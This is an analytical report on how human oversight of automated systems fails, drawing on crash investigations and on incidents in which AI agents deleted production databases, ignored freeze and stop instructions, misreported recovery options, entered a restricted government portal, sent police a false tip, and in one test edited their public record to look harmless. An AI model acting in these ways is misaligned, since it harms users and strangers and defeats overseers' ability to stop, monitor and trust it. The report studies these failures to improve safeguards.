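A deployer can insert known errors into an agent's output and record whether the overseer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or retrain.

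Planted failures can measure an overseer's miss rate, but a small number of them gives only a rough estimate. An overseer who catches ten out of ten could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. For one who catches 30 out of 30, the upper limit is about 10%.

Planted failures might also improve detection by making failures less rare. In the signal detection example, adding 100 planted failures to 1,000 actions would raise the dangerous share from 1% to 10%. The miss rate at the best threshold would fall from 90% to 54%, though reviewers would have 10% more actions to check. These figures come from a calculation rather than an experiment, and Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that the extra alertness may fade after a single success.

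Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the results to judge employees. People may also learn to pass the tests without becoming better overseers.

#### Rotation and breaks

Moving people between tasks, splitting long watches into shifts and enforcing breaks should limit fatigue. But Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so breaks alone would not have solved the problem.

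#### Training and practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, and training in what kinds of error to expect and how to notice one's own attention fading. But in the Polish study, doctors still performed 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies (about 47%) without the software after it was introduced. If AI did cause the fall in detection, that much practice without it was not enough to prevent the fall.

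Teaching people about the risks may not be enough either, as Wu and colleagues' survey suggested.

#### Displays

In the two display experiments in the table, Hossain and colleagues supplied facts that the ordinary screen lacked, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mainly reorganised information that was already available. This difference may explain why only the first display improved detection, though the second experiment was too small to be conclusive. If so, a deployer should first find out which fact would expose a failure, then show it to the overseer.

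### A three-month study of interface design

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, but overseers do the job for months. Faas and colleagues followed the eight tutors who reviewed a statistics assistant's conversations with students, and asked what made the work tolerable or unpleasant. By the sixth week, tutors were calling the work boring and tiring. They were also unsure what counted as good behaviour by the assistant.

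In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a way to save conversations for later
- an inbox with comments on the tutors' feedback
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- a way to send messages to students
- a revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' earlier feedback

Tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. The filter let them spend their effort on more interesting conversations, and the sharing page gave them a sense of community. Seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, and the other reported no change. But the work remained repetitive, and all but one rated their social connection at work as unchanged or lower.

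These results describe how the tutors experienced the work. Faas and colleagues did not measure whether tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes or how the changes affected reviewing time. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and eight people are too few for statistical tests. Boredom could plausibly make people miss more errors, but they may still miss the same ones with a more enjoyable interface.

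Measuring detection would also have required agreement on what counted as an error. One tutor saw a behaviour as a problem in one conversation and the opposite behaviour as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show overseers where they disagree, but that the teaching team or another responsible body has to decide how the assistant should behave.

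## What have driverless cars, aircraft and weapons shown about supervising machines?

The experiments on overseers mostly used planted errors, which could not hurt anyone. Accident investigators study failures that hurt people, often using recordings that show to the second what the machine sensed and what its operator did. They see only cases that ended badly, so their reports can't show how often supervision works, but they show in detail how it can fail.

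### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself around an 11.2-mile loop that Uber had mapped. One employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

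| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The operator |
|---:|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "unknown object", "vehicle" and "bicycle", always outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
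| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the earlier positions, so it could not detect that the pedestrian was crossing the road. The operator saw none of this because her tablet showed only the route and the car's movement along it.

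Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, leaving the operator to handle the emergency.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice and react to the pedestrian. The alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken three seconds to take over after the system signaled that it was disengaging. If she had reacted as quickly this time, she would have needed an alert about 5.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. At that point the system had detected the pedestrian only as an unknown object outside the car's path, and an alert for every such object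 would probably have sounded very often.

The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. But they also blamed Uber for failing to guard against this kind of inattention, which they considered a typical effect of automation. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Its cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

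Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and their braking commands could conflict. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Without driver input, its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance. But a track test in Britain with a crash dummy also found that the standard car could avoid the collision or slow down greatly.

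After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo systems could stay on, and it allowed its own system to brake hard even when this could only soften an impact. It brought back the second operator and installed a camera that raises an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds. The braking changes offer protection even if everyone in the car is distracted.

### The Patriot shootings

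During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, a US jet fired on a Patriot radar, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss on 22 March. It gives this sequence:

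1. The Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. Its flight profile matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.
2. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them.
3. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and no answer came.
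4. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at about 17,900 feet.

The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes.

The Patriot crew were in the loop and had far longer to decide than the operator in Tempe, but they had little information from outside the system they were supposed to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

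The missing reply seemed to confirm the threat, but the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault. It had most likely lost power without the cockpit showing it, so the aircrew did not know that they looked like an enemy. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded it. A missing reply could mean an enemy, a broken transmitter or an incomplete setup, and the battery's crew could not tell which.

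The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria are especially dangerous when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. Most alarms can then be false, in which case a crew that fires on every alarm will mostly hit friendly aircraft. Alarms about an AI agent's dangerous actions can be mostly false for the same reason when those actions are rare.

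Patriot training had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. According to the Ministry of Defence, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. But waiting would have put the crew at risk if the Tornado had been a missile.

The American and British investigations emphasized different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) gives the US account, which attributes the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty equipment and finds that the crew that fired followed the rules without negligence. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules themselves among the contributory factors, along with training and airspace planning. This matters for later rules on human judgment in weapons,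 because a person can make the required decision and still have no independent reason to doubt the machine.

Adding more people did not prevent the second loss. In April, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If all three groups relied on similar radar data and training, their agreement would have been weak evidence that the target was a missile.

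### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, and two copilots were in charge. The French investigator, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

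| Time (UTC) | Instruments and automation | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnect. The displayed speed falls sharply and a stall warning sounds twice, briefly. | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and raises the nose. |
| 2:10:16 | The speed readings are still wrong. | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" and soon begins reading out messages in a disorganised way. |
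| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again after 29 seconds. | The other copilot has asked the pilot flying several times to descend. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning sounds again, this time continuously. | The pilot flying keeps raising the nose. |
| About 2:11:42 | The recorded speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. | The captain returns. |
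| About 2:12:17 | Correct speeds and the stall warning soon return. | The pilot flying lowers the nose. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. | |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. It returned after the pilot flying lowered the nose, which could have made the correct action look like a mistake.

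The automation had behaved as its designers intended. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, it rejected the conflicting speed data, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a control mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The copilots therefore took over just when the aircraft had become harder to fly and its instruments were unreliable. Bainbridge had warned about this situation 26 years earlier.

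The crew had four minutes and 23 seconds between the disconnection and the impact, but the continuous stall warning began after only 46 seconds. According to the BEA, the crash happened partly because the crew made inappropriate control inputs, did not connect the lost speed readings with the right procedure, and did not recognise the stall. In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, the BEA attributes the excessive inputs to the "startle effect" of the disconnection.

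Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months. But according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. Practising the fault in one setting did not prepare them to recognise it in another, where it occurred without warning among several other messages. In a better handover, they would have been told which readings to distrust, which still worked and what to do in the next few seconds.

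### Asking a distant person for advice

Remote assistance is meant to avoid such sudden handovers. The car keeps steering and braking itself, and when it cannot resolve a situation, it sends a request for advice to a person elsewhere. That person might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way around a parked truck, and the car then carries out the manoeuvre using its own sensors. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses this arrangement.

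Human advisers have much more time to intervene if a car can first stop somewhere safe. No remote adviser could have helped the Tempe car in 1.2 seconds, but an adviser can take 30 seconds to help a safely stopped car with a blocked lane. The car must still handle anything that happens too quickly for an adviser, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

A remote assistant gives advice only when the car requests help, so can't protect against a danger the car fails to recognise. The assistant can also make mistakes, because a truck may hide a worker from the camera or the scene may change while the assistant is typing an answer. The car's own collision avoidance therefore has to act as an independent check and be able to override the advice.

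Many cars may also need help at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 600 asks for advice once every five hours and each answer takes one minute. That is two requests a minute on average, so ten advisers could easily keep up. But if a power cut disabled the traffic lights and 300 cars asked at the same moment, the ten advisers would need half an hour to answer them all. An average response time measured on ordinary days would not reveal the risk of such a delay.

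### California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working, and it cited similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets, the second time that year it had halted freeway rides (Potter, *Waymo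 Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The Associated Press and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) do not report whether the cars requested remote advice, which matters because each possible failure needs a different fix. If the cars did not request advice, they probably failed to detect that the road was closed, and hiring more advisers would not solve the problem. If they did, the advice may have been wrong or late, or the cars may have failed to follow it.

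Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can return to California's freeways. Paoletto reports that Waymo plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car. This is the arrangement used in Tempe, so its value will depend on how well Waymo keeps its specialists attentive and whether the car can brake without them.

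#### How the ban fits with Waymo's crash figures

Waymo's cars have a much better overall safety record than human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles and cautions that the result depends on the method. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

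An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had a similar result. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). A good result in one city is therefore only a rough guide to how the same company's cars will perform in another.

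These figures are consistent with the reasons for the ban. Crash counts leave out near misses, such as when a car drives into a construction zone without hitting anyone. Waymo began offering public freeway rides only in November 2025, so its overall record may also be a poor guide to its safety on freeways. And because its cars run similar software, many of them may make the same mistake in the same situation, as the three on Route 101 perhaps did. California stopped one kind of driving because of repeated near misses and let Waymo continue on city streets, where its measured record was good.

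### What carries over to software agents

Software agents can leave an overseer as little time to react as the Tempe car did, as the nine-second database deletion shows. When a person can't react in time, an automatic block has to intervene, as the Volvo's emergency braking could have in Tempe. But software designers can often give the overseer more time by delaying an action, for example by holding an outgoing payment for an hour, while a driver's time to react is limited by how soon the car will reach the pedestrian.

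Poor handovers are a problem with AI agents too, though the danger is usually different. When an agent stops after three hours and asks what to do next, its user has not been following the task and may approve the wrong next step, much as the copilots misread their aircraft. Unlike a pilot, though, the user can normally spend half an hour finding out what happened, because an idle agent is not in immediate danger. The agent should therefore report what it has completed, what has failed and what is still running, with links to the actual files or accounts.

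The problem in the Patriot cases could also arise with approval screens. If an agent labels a folder "temporary" and asks permission to delete it, an approver who sees only that label is in much the same position as the crew who saw only a missile symbol. A separate check of who owns the folder and when someone last used it would give the approver a reason to refuse. If the ownership check returns nothing, the result needs careful handling, because the folder may have no owner or the check may have failed.

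Other features of these cases are harder to reproduce for AI agents. Uber's system would engage only on routes the company had mapped, and Uber limited it to 45 mph and kept it off highways. Engineers call such limits an operational design domain. An agent with a browser and a company password can move between websites, files and accounts that its developer never tested, unless the deployer restricts its access.

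The operators in these cases were also trained for the work. The Tempe operator had completed a three-week course and had driven the same route 73 times with the system on. Training did not prevent any of these accidents, so a short course may not be enough to make an agent's user reliable. Many people who supervise software agents have had no comparable preparation, though, and they may do worse than a professional would.

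### Whether an agent can stop safely

A safe fallback state is a condition a system can enter when it can no longer continue safely. For a car, this usually means slowing down and stopping out of traffic. The Tempe car had such a fallback for planned handovers. When it approached the end of its mapped area, it alerted the operator early and gradually slowed down if the operator did not take over. It had no equally dependable fallback for a sudden emergency.

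Stopping is not always safe, even for a car. Paoletto mentions videos of Waymo cars stuck between railway crossings and stopped at intersections during a power cut. An airliner cannot stop in the air, so its automation has to keep flying or hand over to someone who can fly the plane.

Software agents vary just as much. An agent that only reads documents can stop safely at any moment, but a stop button may make matters worse when an agent is partway through a series of changes. If an agent stops while moving customer records to a new database, the records may be split between the old database and the new one. If it stops after charging a customer but before recording the order, the company will not know that it has to send what the customer paid for.

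Developers can build safe stopping points into some of this work. A database can treat a group of changes as a transaction, so that it applies all of them or none. An agent can also prepare changes on a copy and replace the original only when the copy is complete. Neither method can recall an email, and a payment may need a refund instead, so the deployer has to decide before the run what the agent should do if someone stops it halfway. The deployer can test that decision by interrupting the agent at random points on a copy of the system and checking what condition the copy is left in.

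## How has oversight of AI agents failed in real use?

Most of what the public knows about failures of AI agents comes from news reports, posts by the people affected and statements by the companies involved. These accounts are less detailed than a crash investigator's report and sometimes contradict each other. In several cases, though, they are detailed enough to show which safeguard people were relying on and why it failed.

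### What went wrong in 695 public incidents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents by what broke down between an AI system and the people who used or encountered it. They began with 3,754 records in two public databases, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for product names, tags and titles, then removed duplicates, which left 950 candidates. They checked each candidate against its news reports and dropped 255, for example because the system wasn't an agent or had caused no real failure.

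They also sampled 280 of the records their searches had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the databases would hold about 228 more, so the 695 are roughly three quarters of the relevant records.

Two of the researchers grouped a random sample of 200 incidents by the kind of breakdown, and the team revised the groups more than 16 times before settling on 12 "failure modes", several of which can occur in one incident. The researchers also classified the incidents by how much autonomy the system had when it failed. In 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person took part in each of the system's contributions. In the other 242, the system led the work while people only delegated, approved or observed.

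Eight of the modes bear directly on oversight:

| What failed | All incidents | High autonomy | A high-autonomy example |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | A user could not see that Claude Cowork, while tidying a desktop, was removing a folder with about 15 years of family photos |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 36 | Figma had to disable a whole design feature to stop it from copying Apple's weather app |
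| Overstepping the request | 261 | 91 | A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen |
| Undetected failure | 152 | 38 | Lovable's agent wrote an access check the wrong way round, and more than 170 apps went live with it |
| No time to intervene | 60 | 54 | A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records with no approval gate in the way |
| Failed stop or handover | 42 | 17 | A telecoms firm's software kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it |
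| No effective repair | 42 | 20 | Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition, and recovery largely failed |
| Authority that spreads | 44 | 28 | Amazon's Kiro agent worked with an engineer's elevated permissions |

The remaining modes are confusion about the agent's role, information of unclear origin, gradual drift in behaviour and unhealthy dependence on the system.

Agents overstepped the request in about 38% of the incidents at each level of autonomy. High- and low-autonomy incidents differed most in the time people had to intervene. In 22% of the high-autonomy incidents, someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, compared with 1% of the low-autonomy ones.

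These figures don't measure how often agents fail, because the databases don't record how many tasks agents completed without incident. The databases probably also over-represent severe harm, consumer products and stories in English. Companies rarely publicise failures they catch internally, and the "undetected" incidents include only those that someone eventually noticed. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so the contrast between the two groups partly reflects differences between newer and older products.

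All 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes how it fails but not whether it fails. Their data support the first claim, but supporting the second would require the missing failure rates. One of their examples also counts against the second claim, since an agent that could only report prices could not have bought the eggs.

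Their argument about configuration is more persuasive. A person's options for dealing with a failure depend on what the deployer lets the agent access, where it has to stop and whether its actions can be undone. These choices can also determine whether the same model is harmless or destructive.

### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, the company founder Jason Lemkin was building software with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent deleted his live production database anyway, and he found out only afterwards.

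The freeze should have prevented the deletion, but it was only text in the conversation. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions. If Replit had enforced the freeze by removing the agent's permission to change the database, the command would have failed regardless of how the agent interpreted the conversation.

According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he was able to recover the data manually. He suspected the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. A user who believed the answer might have given up on recoverable data, so after a failure an overseer should check the backups directly.

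Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. Tom's Hardware reports that the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, which Masad said would prevent such deletions "categorically". It also improved its recovery system and announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without risking live code.

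The separation is the strongest of these changes because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. It offers less protection when the task requires changing the live database. For that work, the user still needs a recent backup or an approval gate.

### Amazon's second approver

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, normally requires a second person to approve changes to production systems. In December 2025, an engineer assigned Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a bug. According to press reports, Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

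According to the Financial Times, as relayed by The Decoder, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineer using Kiro did not need anyone else's approval, so the safeguard was missing before the agent started. Wang and colleagues describe Kiro as bypassing the two-person sign-off, which could suggest instead that the agent defeated a check.

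Amazon disputes the press reports. It attributes the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Amazon also calls the newspaper's claim of a second such event "entirely false".

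CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* includes both the reported decision to "delete and re-create the environment" and Amazon's denial that AI was the cause. Both sides agree that the permissions were too broad, and Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But broad permissions do harm only when used destructively, and an engineer might have hesitated to delete a live environment to fix a bug. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before any action. If so, either somebody approved the deletion or somebody had changed the default, and those failures need different remedies.

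Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so a second person must again approve it. But a reviewer who approves an engineer's access may never see what the agent later does with that access. To catch a deletion like this one, the reviewer would have to examine the change itself.

### The nine-second deletion at PocketOS

In 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a database that PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, kept with the cloud provider Railway. The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that it deleted the production database and its attached backups with a single command, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

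With so little time to react, the protection had to be in place beforehand. Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, identifies several places where it was missing:

- The agent found an access token, a stored credential that works like a password, on the user's computer. Railway offers tokens that work for only one project, but this one opened the whole account.
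- Railway's website held every deletion for 48 hours so that customers could undo it. The agent sent its command through the programming interface, where deletion was immediate.
- The deletion extended to the backups, which then appeared unavailable to the customer.

The companies' accounts differ most on the backups. Crane believed that the agent had wiped them, and early messages from Railway suggested that the data could not be recovered. But Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and Tom's Hardware reports that it restored the database, apparently in full. PocketOS suffered a long outage but not the permanent loss that the first reports described.

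Railway now also holds deletions made through its API for 48 hours and delays the deletion of backups, so a customer who checks the account once a day could reverse the same mistake. But the delay covers only Railway's own delete command. An agent with access to the database could still empty its tables one by one, and the customer would need a backup to restore the data.

Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made it easy to create a token with too much access, and says the company will revisit this. Abdelwahab also uses the post to promote Railway's own tools for agents, claiming that their fixed set of actions makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent can misuse an action it is allowed to take.

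### OpenClaw and the ignored stop commands

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run on a user's own computer and take instructions through a messaging app. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, connected it to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent started deleting messages without asking.

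Yue had instructed the agent to get her approval before acting. This worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its earlier conversation to make room, and she reported that her instruction was lost when it did. The test could not have revealed this problem because the small inbox never forced the agent to condense anything. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that Yue had already deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive. Claude Code can also lose a user's restriction when it condenses a conversation.

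Her second safeguard was that she could interrupt the agent. She noticed the problem quickly, and her screenshots show her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going until she ran to the computer and ended the program there.

Accounts of the damage differ. Wang and colleagues report that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it "attempted to delete" emails. One command in the screenshots mentions moving mail to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days, so some of the emails may have been recoverable.

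A test version of OpenClaw numbered for 24 February, the day after Willison's post, added phrases that halt the agent. According to the release notes, these include "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", which match two of Yue's three commands. The third might still fail because the software recognises a stop phrase only when it appears on its own.

A longer list helps, but a person in a hurry will not always use a phrase on it. A stop button that ends the program directly would not depend on wording. In several of the incidents Wang and colleagues examined, people regained control only from outside the conversation, through a second device, an administrator or, in the case of a loudspeaker playing music at 2 am, the police.

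### Incidents that affected strangers

Lemkin, Crane and Yue noticed the failures because their own data were disappearing. Failures are harder to notice when an agent affects strangers, who may not know it exists. Three organisations disclosed incidents of this kind from the summer of 2026. The dates in the table come from AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) and Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

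| Incident | Who reported finding it | Time from first action to discovery | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in an AISI test target real people and organisations | AISI's security team | About 3 days (25 to 28 July) | AISI stopped the runs within about an hour |
| An OpenAI model enters a restricted part of an Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI | At most 84 days (from 18 June) | OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September |
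| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip about a murder | Anthropic | 72 days (18 July to 28 September) | Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October |

#### The UK institute's cyber test

AISI tested how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the agents were less restricted than public products. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real targets or otherwise outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

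In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code also took the precaution of opening it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on "human vigilance".

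The maintainer refused a dangerous request, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do. They were in a better position to review it carefully, because maintainers of open-source projects expect to examine code from strangers and this one had no stake in the agent finishing its task. One refusal can't show how often maintainers would catch such an attempt, but it is a reason to have someone independent of the agent's work approve its most consequential changes.

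AISI's own monitoring was slower. Nobody had built a monitor to follow this evaluation live, so its security team noticed unusual data transfers through general monitoring, after the agent had been active for up to three days. After someone challenged the agent, it had also edited some of its earlier public activity to look harmless, which is a reason to keep the trace where an agent cannot change it.

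Several things contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits, but agents also went outside the limits when the instructions were correct. AISI had not explicitly told the agents to leave real people alone, because it did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction. It also says it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

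Going by the counts, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) involved such actions, but that rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

AISI is tightening its network controls, adding live monitoring that can block actions, and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It published an update on its security changes on 1 October and an analysis of the model's behaviour on 23 October, according to AISI's blog.

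#### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia reached restricted areas of a government website for Medicare statistics. The government found that the agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

OpenAI and the Australian government disagree about what an OpenAI model did in a Medicare portal. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the model accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Both OpenAI and Albanese said there was no evidence that the model had reached patients' personal records.

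A boundary on the website should have kept the model out, whatever it had been asked to research. The more damaging failure for OpenAI was its delay in revealing the breach. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that Albanese said it took "way too long". The 84 days include the time OpenAI took to discover the access and then to tell the agency. Better monitoring would shorten only the time to discovery, while prompt notification depends on someone at the company having the duty to notify outsiders.

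Delays continued after OpenAI contacted Services Australia. Albanese spoke publicly two weeks later, on 24 September, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra. Late notice also makes disputes like the one about the written files harder to settle, because the affected organisation has to reconstruct events from months earlier and may no longer have all its logs.

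#### Anthropic's tests on real websites

Anthropic set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, one of those pages was a Philadelphia police site about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model submitted a statement from an invented witness who recalled seeing a person "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description of the killer.

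As a safeguard, Anthropic had told the model not to sign in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal details, buy anything or make destructive submissions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). These prohibitions did not mention ordinary forms, and any limit set in advance can have gaps like this. A technical block on sending data to outside sites would have covered all forms, including this one.

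The police said that their system had flagged the tip as spam and that nobody passed it on to investigators. That limited the harm, but a detective who followed up might have discovered earlier that the witness did not exist. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and stressed that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

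Anthropic's October report also describes Claude models that exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions on paid data. The company has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Removing access limits the models much more firmly than adding prohibitions would, but evaluations without the internet may reveal less about how a model behaves online.

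### Why discovery took so long

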